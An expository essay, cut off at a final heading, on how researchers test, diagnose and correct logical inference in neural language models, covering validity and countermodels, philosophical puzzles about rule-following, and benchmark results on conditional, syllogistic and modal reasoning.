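# Testing, Diagnosing and Correcting Inference in Neural Language Models

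## Valid inference and what a language model learns of it

A neural language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them for tasks where a conclusion has to follow from other statements, such as reading a contract or interpreting a test result. No programmer wrote the rules these models use to draw conclusions, so researchers have to test whether the inferences are sound, find the source of the faulty ones, and look for ways to correct them without damaging the sound ones.

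Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, give an example of such a fault. A model may correctly reproduce the statement that if a patient has a brain aneurysm, a CT scan will show bleeding or swelling. Told that the scan shows no bleeding, it then concludes that the patient has no aneurysm. But a patient could have an aneurysm and a scan that shows swelling without bleeding, in which case both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The inference is invalid whether or not the first premise is medically accurate. To rule out an aneurysm using that premise, a doctor would need a scan that shows neither bleeding nor swelling.

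### Validity, form and countermodel

The patient with swelling is a countermodel, a described situation in which the premises of an inference are true and its conclusion is false. An inference is valid if it has no countermodel. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) uses a strict version of this definition, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. The conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whatever the words mean, except for logical words such as "if", "not", "or", "some" and "must", whose meanings stay fixed. If "A is to the left of B" is true, "B is to the right of A" must be true too, but this inference is not logically valid in the strict sense because it depends on the meanings of "left" and "right". Inferring "something is to the left of B" is valid because it does not depend on those meanings.

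Validity does not guarantee a true conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example of an argument that if university fees are high, only rich students will enroll, and that since fees are high, only rich students will enroll. Someone who doubts the conclusion can accept the inference and reject a premise. An invalid inference can still provide evidence for its conclusion. If all swans observed so far have been white, there is reason to expect the next one to be white, though it may be black. *Denying the Antecedent* (Stone, 2012) defends the textbook fallacy in its title on this ground, arguing that it cannot prove a position false but can provide evidence that the position is probably false. The same may hold for the aneurysm example. If bleeding is more common in patients with an aneurysm than in patients without one, the absence of bleeding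 makes an aneurysm less likely. The model's error is to treat a conclusion as settled when the premises at most make it probable, so a fair test has to make clear whether the model should judge what must follow from the premises or what they make probable.

Validity does not depend on subject matter, so logicians study it by replacing the subject matter with letters. The aneurysm inference becomes "if A then B or C; not B; so not A". Lei and colleagues define a reasoning pattern the same way, as premises and a goal built from placeholders, and two inferences share a pattern when they fill the same placeholders differently. A reader can check every case of a pattern this small. Each of the three letters is either true or false, which gives eight combinations. If the conditional counts as false only when A is true and B and C are both false, the only countermodel has A true, B false and C true.

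Another way to expose a bad pattern is to fill its placeholders with plain facts. If Napoleon was a parent, he was a mother or a father; he was not a mother; so he was not a parent. A single instance with true premises and a false conclusion, such as this one, is enough to show that the pattern is invalid. Aristotle already used this method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* explains. Even after a thousand instances with true conclusions, the next one could fail, so establishing validity requires either a proof or a complete search through the possible cases.

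### The patterns that tests use

Much research on language models concerns inferences from a conditional, a statement of the form "if A then B", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. The examples below, adapted from Holliday and colleagues, all start from the premise "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding".

| Pattern | Form | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B; A; so B | Mary was there, so Sue was there | Valid |
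| Modus tollens | If A then B; not B; so not A | Sue was not there, so Mary was not there | Valid |
| Affirming the consequent | If A then B; B; so A | Sue was there, so Mary was there | Invalid |
| Denying the antecedent | If A then B; not A; so not B | Mary was not there, so Sue was not there | Invalid |

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) distinguishes the four patterns by whether the second premise concerns the antecedent or the consequent, and whether it affirms or denies it. A wedding that Sue attended without Mary is a counterexample to both invalid patterns. The aneurysm inference looks like modus tollens, but it is invalid because it denies the antecedent after denying only half of the consequent.

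Classical logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false or B is true, but Holliday and colleagues warn that almost no specialist accepts this as the meaning of the English word "if". On the classical reading, "if someone flips this fair coin, it will land heads" becomes more probable as a flip becomes less likely, but its probability should stay at one half. The classical reading also lets one infer "if it's raining hard, it's not raining" from "if it's raining, it's not raining hard". On the most popular alternative, "if A then B" means that B holds in all the relevant situations in which A holds. The choice between these two accounts doesn't change which of the four patterns in the table are valid. With more complex conditionals, though, a tester who scores answers by the classical reading may mark a correct answer wrong.

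Syllogisms, the other staple of these tests, consist of four kinds of statements about classes of things: all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, and some S are not P. "All S are P" contradicts "some S are not P", and "no S are P" contradicts "some S are P", so exactly one statement in each pair is true. A syllogism has two premises that share one term, and its conclusion connects the other two terms. "All cats are animals; some animals are dogs; so some cats are dogs" has this form but is invalid.

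The tester also has to decide whether "every S is P" requires that there be any S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* describes a long dispute over this question. Aristotle's logic accepts the pattern "all dragons breathe fire; all dragons are animals; so some animals breathe fire". Modern logic rejects it, because both premises count as true in modern logic when there are no dragons. Adding the premise that dragons exist makes the inference valid on either view.

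Finally, some tests use "must" and "might". The standard analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, interprets these words in terms of a range of possible worlds. "Necessarily A" is true if A holds in all of them, and "possibly A" is true if A holds in at least one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, the worlds can be situations, stages of a process or states of information, and necessity covers only those accessible from the situation in question. Which ones are accessible depends on the kind of "must". When a speaker concludes that it must be raining, the accessible situations are those that the speaker's information leaves open. For a rule that visitors must sign in, they are those in which everyone meets the requirements. The kind of "must" therefore affects which inferences are valid. "Necessarily A, so A" is valid,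 but it doesn't follow from the rule that visitors do sign in.

A countermodel for a modal inference is usually a set of situations. Suppose a doctor knows that a scan must show bleeding or swelling. It does not follow that the scan must show bleeding or that it must show swelling, because the doctor's information may allow two situations, one with only bleeding and another with only swelling.

### How a language model produces an answer

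A neural network consists of many simple units in layers, with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The numbers that the units compute while the network processes a particular input are its activations. A small early network shows the arithmetic. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network in the 1980s that took in the sounds of a verb's root form and put out the sounds of a past tense. Every input unit had an activation *a* of 1 or 0, and each output unit *i* added up the activations of the input units *j*, multiplied by the weights *w* of their connections:

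net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼ wᵢⱼ*

The further this sum rose above a threshold, the more likely the output unit was to switch on. In training, the network compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the weights from the active input units went up slightly, and if it was on when it should have been off, they went down.

Present-day language models have many layers, billions of weights and a more elaborate method of adjusting them, but weights and activations have the same roles. The weights stay fixed after training. The model computes new activations for each text, which form a list of numbers (a vector) at each layer and word position. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

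The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, adjusting its weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions with exemplary answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. For mathematics or computer code, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward. Pre-training does not specifically target valid inference, because people write both good and bad arguments and a model has to predict both to predict their texts well.

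A tester can ask a model to give its verdict immediately, which is called direct answering, or to reason in writing first. In one of their set-ups, Holliday and colleagues instruct models to reply only "yes" or "no", so any inference has to take place in the activations before that word. With written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, the model first produces intermediate text, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length in this way before they answer.

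The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that did not write out its reasoning first answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. Because the defence came after the answer, it cannot have contributed to it. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly settling on a coffee bean. But it also said that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit because being up high or being drowned was not essential to them, which is not a reason to think they fit. Even written reasoning that ends in the right answer may contain steps that do not support it.

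### What it means to follow a rule

Older artificial intelligence programs, such as the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, contained explicit rules. People wrote down what a specialist knew as a long list of if–then rules, which could take several person-years, according to Davis in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*. Having written rules made it easier to correct mistakes. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter on a program called TEIRESIAS, follows an expert who notices a mistaken conclusion, uses the program's explanations to track down the problem, and supplies a new rule. The textbook section *Knowledge-Level Debugging* describes how people can find such errors by considering only what the symbols mean and what is true in the world.

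The search is mechanical and starts at the rule that produced the false conclusion. If all the conditions of that rule were true, the rule is wrong. If one of them was false, the search moves to whatever produced that condition and repeats the check. Suppose an expert system had told our patient with swelling that there was no aneurysm. The search would end at a rule such as "if there is no bleeding, then there is no aneurysm", and its author could delete the rule or add "and no swelling" to its condition.

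A neural network has no such line. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result, and training produces a web of connections that no human can easily decipher. The network's behaviour can still be regular. Rumelhart and McClelland compare this to a honeycomb, which has a pattern that a simple rule describes, though the rule is not written anywhere in the wax. An unwritten rule is a regularity of this kind in a system's inferences.

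"The rule the model follows" can therefore mean the rule that the model states when asked, the rule that its answers fit, or the rule that its mechanism carries out. People can follow a rule that they cannot state. Most English speakers, for example, form past tenses correctly but could not explain how. A model may instead state the correct rule but give answers that fit a different one. Asked about the aneurysm, it might correctly explain that one has to exclude both bleeding and swelling, while its answers fit the rule "if any part of the consequent is false, deny the antecedent". The mechanism behind those answers might be cruder still, leading the model to accept every argument whose second premise and conclusion both contain a negation. That would produce the same verdicts on the aneurysm inference and on every ordinary case of modus tollens. The difference would show only on an item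 such as "no aneurysm, so no bleeding", which the crude mechanism would lead the model to accept and the other rule would not. A test without such items cannot distinguish between the two, and some philosophers have argued that no finite set of answers could settle which rule lies behind them. The mechanism may also be a patchwork that no compact rule describes.

This is why testing, diagnosis and correction are separate tasks. Testing compares a model's answers with the correct verdicts, which provides evidence about the rule the answers fit. Diagnosis means finding what in the network produces those answers. Finding relevant information inside the network is not enough, since, as Kean and Boix-Adsera point out, researchers can often read out information that the network doesn't use. Correction has to change what the model does, and Lei and colleagues require the corrected model to give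 the right answer on the examples used for the repair, on all other instances of the same pattern (generality), and on everything it already got right (locality). A repair can work on the examples used for it but fail the locality requirement. For example, if a model stopped concluding "not A" from the denial of anything in the consequent, it would no longer make the mistake about the aneurysm, but it would also lose modus tollens.

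## What theory says about identifying and changing an unwritten rule

A tester can collect only a finite set of answers, while a rule of inference covers an unlimited number of cases. So more than one rule will fit any set of answers, however large. Telling a system which rule to use avoids this ambiguity, but the system may accept the statement and go on inferring as before.

### Many rules fit the same answers

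For example, a program could look up its verdicts on the four conditional patterns using only the two features by which Kean and Boix-Adsera classify them. It would return "valid" if the second premise affirms the antecedent or denies the consequent, and "invalid" otherwise. It would score 100% on all four patterns without reading the conclusion, let alone checking whether the conclusion could be false when the premises are true.

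Adding a third premise, "if B then A", to each item means that, given "if A then B", A and B must be either both true or both false. This makes "B, so A" and "not A, so not B" valid, but the lookup still returns "invalid" for both.

| Second premise and conclusion | Lookup | Correct, given "if A then B" | Correct, given "if B then A" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, so B | Valid | Valid | Valid |
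| Not B, so not A | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| B, so A | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Not A, so not B | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

A programmer could patch the lookup to return "valid" if the second premise affirms the antecedent or denies the consequent of any conditional among the premises. The patched version gets all eight items right, but it still doesn't check the conclusion, so it also returns "valid" for "if A then B; A; so not B".

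If a test leaves out *m* possible items, 2*ᵐ* ways of assigning verdicts to them are consistent with the answers on the test. Testing only the four original patterns leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of verdicts on the four extended ones. Adding those four items to the test rules out 15 of the 16, but the same calculation then applies to whatever the larger test omits. A well-chosen test can rule out particular rival rules by including items on which they give different verdicts. To find out whether a network computes something like the lookup's two features, researchers also have to examine its activations.

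The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical conclusion in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses at length. Suppose that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

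x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past sums fit both functions, so the sceptic argues that 5 is the answer that agrees with past usage. The person might appeal to a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. Wittgenstein had already made the point that any interpretation of a rule can itself be interpreted in different ways, as *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains.

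Unlike a tester, who has limited evidence, Kripke's sceptic grants access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour, and argues that none of these facts makes it true that the person meant addition. If the sceptic is right, even complete knowledge of a language model's weights would not settle which rule the model follows. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, treating the training data like the person's past sums. They conclude that success on further unfamiliar items does not establish that a model has acquired the rule, because those items are also finite in number.

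### Rules as dispositions

The standard reply is that the rule a person follows depends on what they are disposed to do, including in cases that never arise. A person means addition if they would answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if nobody asks. This reply is unusually concrete for a language model, because its weights fix its dispositions for any text short enough for it to process. A model that used the lookup would therefore differ from one that checked for countermodels, even if no tester tried an item on which their answers differed.

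One difficulty is that a person's dispositions cover only some numbers. Others are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all of the person's dispositions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. Paul Boghossian, another philosopher, replies that the glass could be there unchanged, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such long numbers. This difficulty hardly matters for testing inference, because few people need a verdict on an argument too long for a model to process.

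A more serious difficulty is that if dispositions determine meaning, consistent mistakes can count as correct. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. On this view, the person means a different function by "plus", and 28 is correct. Similarly, a model might always infer A from "if A then B" and B. If its dispositions determine what "if" means in its outputs, the word could mean "if and only if", and the inference would be valid. Jared Warren proposes counting only stable dispositions under normal conditions, such as when a person is clear-headed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who meant quus and consistently got it wrong could have the same stable dispositions as someone who meant plus.

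Barman and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is in practice to tell whether a model has slipped or used a different method. They gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers and asked them to record every step. Each step adds the last digits and any carry, writes the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, and removes the digits it has used. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got 90% of the sums right for five-digit numbers and 39% for 35-digit numbers. If every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, a score of 90% over five steps would imply about 48% over 35 steps (0.9⁷), which is fairly close to the actual result. The scores alone would therefore fit a model that follows the rule with occasional slips. But only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. Some of the faulty records may contain slips that did not affect the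 sum, but the correct sums are still poor evidence that the model used the rule. Another open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, fell from 82% to 0%, where the same calculation would predict 25%. Neither is among the strongest current models.

Kripke also objects that a disposition determines only what someone will answer, whereas a rule has to determine what they should answer. In the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, correctness depends on a community whose members check and correct one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) therefore argues that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because it does not take part in such a practice. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, count the human ratings used in training as correction, so on their view chat models do take part, at least during training. A tester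 doesn't have to settle this dispute, because logic and the ordinary meaning of "if" determine the correct verdicts. A model that departs from them has made a mistake by that standard, whatever "if" might mean in its outputs.

This still leaves open which regularity produced the answers. Choosing the simplest one that fits may favour the wrong candidate for the four conditional patterns, since checking two features takes less work than searching for a countermodel. The philosopher David Lewis uses a similar preference to reject quaddition, because adding large numbers continues what the person did before and quadding them does not.

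### Why a system may not use a rule that it accepts

A statement of a rule can at least specify which rule is meant, as far as words allow. Lewis Carroll described the problem with relying on statements in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

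The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C down, but it still does not accept Z. It first wants to add (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It accepts D, then asks for (E): if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Each addition gives the Tortoise another premise, but it still has not inferred Z. When the narrator of *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* returns some months later, the list has reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

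To reach Z, the Tortoise has to infer it, not just agree that it follows. Similarly, the if–then rules in an expert system had no effect without a program that applied them, and adding a sentence to the list of rules about how to apply them could not have replaced that program.

Kripke developed a related argument in the 1970s, which Romina Padró (now publishing as Romina Birman) named the adoption problem. It concerns principles such as universal instantiation, which lets us infer "this raven is black" from "all ravens are black". *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) describes a reasonable and cooperative person who cannot make such inferences. The person believes that all ravens are black and that there is a raven in a closed box, but does not conclude that the raven is black. Someone then tells them that every universal statement implies each of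 its instances, and they believe it.

To use this new belief, the person has to reason that all universal statements imply their instances, that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement, and that it therefore implies its instances. But this reasoning is itself universal instantiation, which the person cannot perform, and anyone who could would not have needed the principle. Padró concludes that adopting certain basic principles by accepting them is either unnecessary or impossible.

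The argument assumes that people apply a principle by reasoning from it as a premise. Several replies reject this assumption or another one the argument makes. Lixandru (2025) argues in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* that the person in the example has not understood the principle because they lack the concept "all", which people acquire through activities such as searching for and finding things.

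Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, argue that the problem does not arise for every rule. Suppose someone cannot infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". They can learn the principle "if a particular thing has a property, then something has that property", substitute the paper and its colour to get "if this paper is white, then something is white", and apply modus ponens. Neither step uses the rule they are learning. Cohnitz and Nicolai think that anyone who speaks a language can already make such substitutions. They accept that nobody could adopt unrestricted modus ponens from scratch in this way. But most revisions that logicians seriously propose involve giving up or restricting a rule, and giving up a rule requires no new inferential ability. Intuitionists, for instance, no longer accept "A or not A" as a general law.

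Boghossian and Wright are less optimistic. In *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024), they agree that Kripke's version of the problem rests on assumptions one can resist, but argue that a similar difficulty remains for a significant class of basic principles.

On Cohnitz and Nicolai's account, a language model that can already substitute and apply modus ponens can in principle use a new rule stated in its prompt. Correcting a fallacy should be easier, since the model only has to stop accepting "B, so A". But some models ignore definitions that a tester has just given them. In another of Barman and colleagues' experiments, models turned a word problem into a formula and then applied it to new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas out of 214. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the numbers were much more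 demanding. Many of these failures are probably arithmetic errors, so they are only indirect evidence about logic, but they show that a model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it.

The same gap affects attempts to read a model's rules from its beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list an AI system's attitudes towards propositions, such as what it believes or wants. A complete list for the Tortoise would include A, B, C and every later statement, but would not reveal that the Tortoise never infers Z. Chalmers also suggests "mechanism logging", which would record the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. To identify a rule of inference, researchers would need something like mechanism logging that shows how some beliefs lead to others.

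### What training changes

*Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts 2023) treats inference as a skill. On this view, as Fairbank and Hlobil summarise it, the person in the raven example could learn universal instantiation from a coach, who would tell them what to infer and when until they could do it alone. The learner can do this without the coach stating the principle and without using it as a premise. Supporters of the adoption problem can agree, since they deny only that accepting a principle is enough to change how someone reasons.

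Devitt and Roberts write about people, but their reasoning also applies to neural networks. Fine-tuning changes a model's dispositions directly by adjusting its weights. The model does not have to understand a statement of the rule or work out that the rule applies to the case at hand, so Carroll's regress never starts. Philosophers might object that such a change is not rational, and Fairbank and Hlobil report a comparison with swallowing a pill that happens to make someone see a logical connection. That objection matters to whether people can choose their logic on rational grounds, but a developer who wants a model to stop making invalid inferences can set it aside.

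However, training brings back the problem of the finite set of answers. A network trained only on the four conditional patterns could learn the two-feature lookup and make no errors on its training examples. Adding examples with the extra premise "if B then A" would penalise that lookup, but not its patched version. Which of the remaining rules the network learns depends partly on its architecture and on how it represents its input. Developers can try to influence this. Barman and colleagues examined six methods from the literature for improving addition, but none prevented a sharp drop in accuracy on numbers much longer than those in training.

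### Whether the inferences depend on form or on meaning

Arai and Tsugawa argue that what models learn from their training is not formal logic. They start from material inference, a notion that the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed. "This is an apple, so this is a fruit" is a good inference because of what "apple" and "fruit" mean. Sellars and Brandom think that it doesn't need the premise "all apples are fruits", which a defender of formal logic would say is hidden in it. They think that formal rules come later, to make explicit what people already do.

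According to Arai and Tsugawa, language models fit this account because they learn inference from patterns of word use, without anyone giving them logical rules. On this view, a model's logical inference is an imperfect by-product of its weights. If so, a model could reason reliably about apples and fruit but unreliably when the same form of inference involves unfamiliar content.

Much of this argument concerns where the inferences come from, which does not determine what they depend on. A network that learned only from examples could still acquire a mechanism that responds to "if" and "not" in the same way whatever the subject matter. The evidence that models handle formal logic badly is also thin. Arai and Tsugawa cite three studies of whether models recognise that one text follows from another, two of them from 2019, before present-day chat models existed. Errors in such studies could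 equally come from an imperfect formal mechanism. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge a tension between Brandom's theory, which deals in separate propositions, and a network, which computes with continuous vectors.

Nonsense words offer a partial test. If a model accepts "if the blick is red, the dax is round; the blick is red; so the dax is round", it cannot be relying on the meanings of "blick" and "dax". An inferentialist could answer that the model has learned how people use "if", which would also be a pattern of word use. The two accounts are then hard to tell apart in simple cases like this one, and it is more useful to ask how much a model's verdicts change when the subject matter changes but the form stays the same.

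## Tests of single inference patterns

A tester can measure how far a model's verdicts depend on logical form by keeping one inference pattern fixed and varying the subject matter, the order of the premises and the wording of the question. Each pattern gets its own score, so an average does not hide a weakness on one of them.

### How researchers build the tests

Holliday and colleagues wrote one example of each pattern by hand, such as the wedding example of modus tollens. They used other language models to write 19 more with different content, including one about an alien visiting Mars and a robot visiting Jupiter, and corrected these by hand. Another 20 examples used nonsense words, as in "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that knowledge of the world could not help. They also swapped the order of the premises in patterns that had two.

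The rate at which a model answered "yes" to the ordinary version of a pattern correlated strongly (0.85) with its rate for the nonsense version. Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" made little difference to the answers on affirming the consequent. Asking "Is this form of argument logically valid?" changed the answers more. Some models then accepted fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid inferences. The new question may have made them more reluctant to say "yes" without making them any better at telling valid inferences from fallacies.

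Guessing gives a score of 50% on yes–no questions, but a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on every valid pattern and 0% on every invalid one. Its average then depends on how many of each the test contains. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, deal with this by reporting the worse of two accuracies:

floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is correct, accuracy where "no" is correct)

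A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. The small model Qwen3-0.6B had a floor of 0.095, even though its overall accuracy was 54.8%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On questions worded without a negation, it accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones.

### Errors in the models of 2024

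Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models, all now superseded, on inference patterns that logicians agree are valid or invalid. When the models answered directly, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, got 89.5% right, and several small models scored around 50%. When they wrote out their reasoning, Mistral 7B improved from 49% to 70% and Claude 3 Opus from 74% to 90%. GPT-4 Turbo, already near the top, improved only from 87% to 91.5%.

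Almost every model, including the best ones, accepted two invalid patterns with "must" and "might". In the first, they inferred "must be A or must be B" from "must be A or B", the same mistake as in the earlier example of the doctor's scan. In the second, they inferred from "the keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs" that the keys might be in both places at once.

Another fault appears only when one compares a model's answers to different patterns. Suppose that Fido the dog is either inside or outside, and nobody knows which. It seems true that if Fido is not inside, he must be outside. It is not true that he must be outside, since he might be inside. These two premises do not imply that he is inside, although the argument looks like modus tollens. The "must" in the first premise holds only on the supposition that Fido is not inside, and the second premise does not include that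 supposition.

Many models accepted arguments of this kind. Some of them rejected the same argument when the second premise was "Fido might not be outside". Whatever the right verdict on the original argument, these answers are inconsistent:

1. "Fido might not be outside" implies "it is not the case that Fido must be outside". The models accepted this.
2. "If Fido is not inside, he must be outside" and "it is not the case that Fido must be outside" together imply "Fido is inside". The models accepted this too.
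3. It follows from 1 and 2 that the conditional and "Fido might not be outside" also imply "Fido is inside". The models rejected this.

Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from simple cases of modus tollens. The argument in step 2 puts "not" in front of the consequent, as modus tollens does, but the one in step 3 does not. They found the same inconsistency in a pair of arguments that use "or" instead of "if". When they asked leading models the related questions in a single conversation, the answers were still often inconsistent and depended on the order of the questions. A tester can detect this kind of inconsistency without deciding which logic of "must" is correct.

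### Later models

Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, included o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, among the models they tested. Their premises paired common first names with everyday activities, as in "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". Each pattern had a plain version, one about what is certain and one about what is possible. They also asked people the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three versions.

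| | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100 | 77.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 91.9 | 99.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3 | 51.5 | 66.1 | 78.8 |
| People | 90.1 | 62.8 | 22.5 | 41.1 |

The scores for o1 and Gemini come from their answers to 2,000 sampled questions, while the score for Llama is the probability it assigned to the right answer relative to the wrong one. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little. But o1 made no mistakes on either fallacy, and people accepted affirming the consequent more than three times out of four.

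The weak result for o1 on modus tollens comes entirely from questions about certainty, since it answered every plain question and every question about possibility correctly. If the three versions were equally common in the sample, it got about a third of the "certain" version of modus tollens right (3 × 77.5% − 200% = 32.5%). These questions have the form "if it is not certain that A, then it is certain that B; it is not certain that B; so it is certain that A". Wang and Shi count this as valid, as standard modal logic does, but it closely resembles the argument about Fido. Some of the answers they score as errors may come from a different reading of "if" and "certain".

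Hasan and colleagues tested more recent models on inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". Their 29 models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though most were much smaller. The researchers switched off written reasoning where they could. Only nine models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 0.675, followed by Sonnet at 0.642. Opus had a floor of 0.570.

These floors make the strong models look worse than they are, because of the way the test handles negated questions. For example, a model is told that Savir might be at a party and has to say whether it is false that Savir will probably be there. The test counts "yes" as correct because "might" does not imply "probably". But the conclusion may still be true even though it does not follow from the premise. Opus rejected 87% of the invalid inferences in questions without a negation, but gave the expected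 answer to only 25% of the negated questions about them. Another negated form, "Does it not follow that…?", can sound like a request for agreement, and Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet and Opus all scored at least 60 points lower on it than on the other negated forms. On questions about whether it is valid, or whether it is invalid, to conclude something, Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, Sonnet 88% and Opus 84%.

Wording also mattered within a single pattern. "Probably A" and "probably B" do not together imply "probably both A and B". For example, two independent events with a probability of 0.6 each have a 0.36 chance of occurring together. Sonnet rejected this inference 96.5% of the time when it concerned two people attending the same event, but 56.5% of the time when it concerned one person doing two things. Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 100% to 4%. The examples may explain part of the drop. In one, Savir will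 probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. If the presentation is at the event, Savir cannot give it without attending, so the conclusion does follow. Changing the subject matter can thus add an unstated premise, even when the tester does not intend to change the logic.

A model's direct answers are also weak evidence of what it can do when it reasons first. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) reports tests that change the stated rules for necessity and possibility. Turning on written reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on the same prompts from 4.4% to 88.1%.

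### Judging validity and finding countermodels

A model that correctly judges an argument invalid may not be able to say why. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) therefore tests three skills separately. In 600 of its 1,500 items, the model translates a sentence into a logical formula. In another 300, it receives an invalid argument and has to supply a countermodel. In the remaining 600, it reads several premises and six possible conclusions and has to pick out what must follow.

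One of their countermodel examples uses the argument "everything that is F is G; *a* is G; so *a* is F", a relative of affirming the consequent. The language model has to describe a world containing only the objects 0 and 1. A correct answer is that F applies to 0, G applies to both objects, and *a* names 1. Everything that is F is then also G, and *a* is G, but *a* is not F.

A program generated the arguments, and the solver Z3 checked them. An inference is valid if its premises and the negation of its conclusion cannot all be true, which a solver can check. Rabern and colleagues restricted the test to a part of logic in which every formula needs at most two variables. This part of logic can express sentences such as "A human chased a donkey that chased it", and a method exists for settling whether any inference in it is valid. Z3 also checked the language models' answers, accepting any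 formula equivalent to the correct one and any countermodel that made the premises true and the conclusion false.

GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity but 10.0% on countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%. The reasoning model o3 scored 98.8% on validity, 98.7% on countermodels and 95.3% on translation. Qwen3-32B, the other reasoning model in the test, also did well on all three tasks.

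Rabern and colleagues conclude that the ordinary chat models may reach correct verdicts without looking for countermodels. However, the tasks are not equally hard, because a random guess among the six conclusions is right about 17% of the time, while a countermodel fails if a single detail is wrong. Formatting explains only part of the gap. Of the 2,020 incorrect countermodels across all models, 72.9% were complete and well formed but did not refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false. The validity errors also support their conclusion, since 58.4% of the wrong answers included the correct conclusion along with others that did not follow, which a successful search for countermodels would have eliminated. The prompts for both tasks allowed written reasoning, so direct answering did not cause the gap. When Rabern and colleagues trained a small model on translation and countermodels,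 its validity judgments did not improve.

Half of the translation and validity items used words in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, as in "All raths are uffish". On average, the models scored 83.0% on validity in English and 84.4% in nonsense, and 70.7% and 69.2% on translation. This is evidence that models can draw inferences about unfamiliar subject matter. Familiar subject matter could still mislead them, which the nonsense items don't test because their conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable.

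### Who sets the right answer

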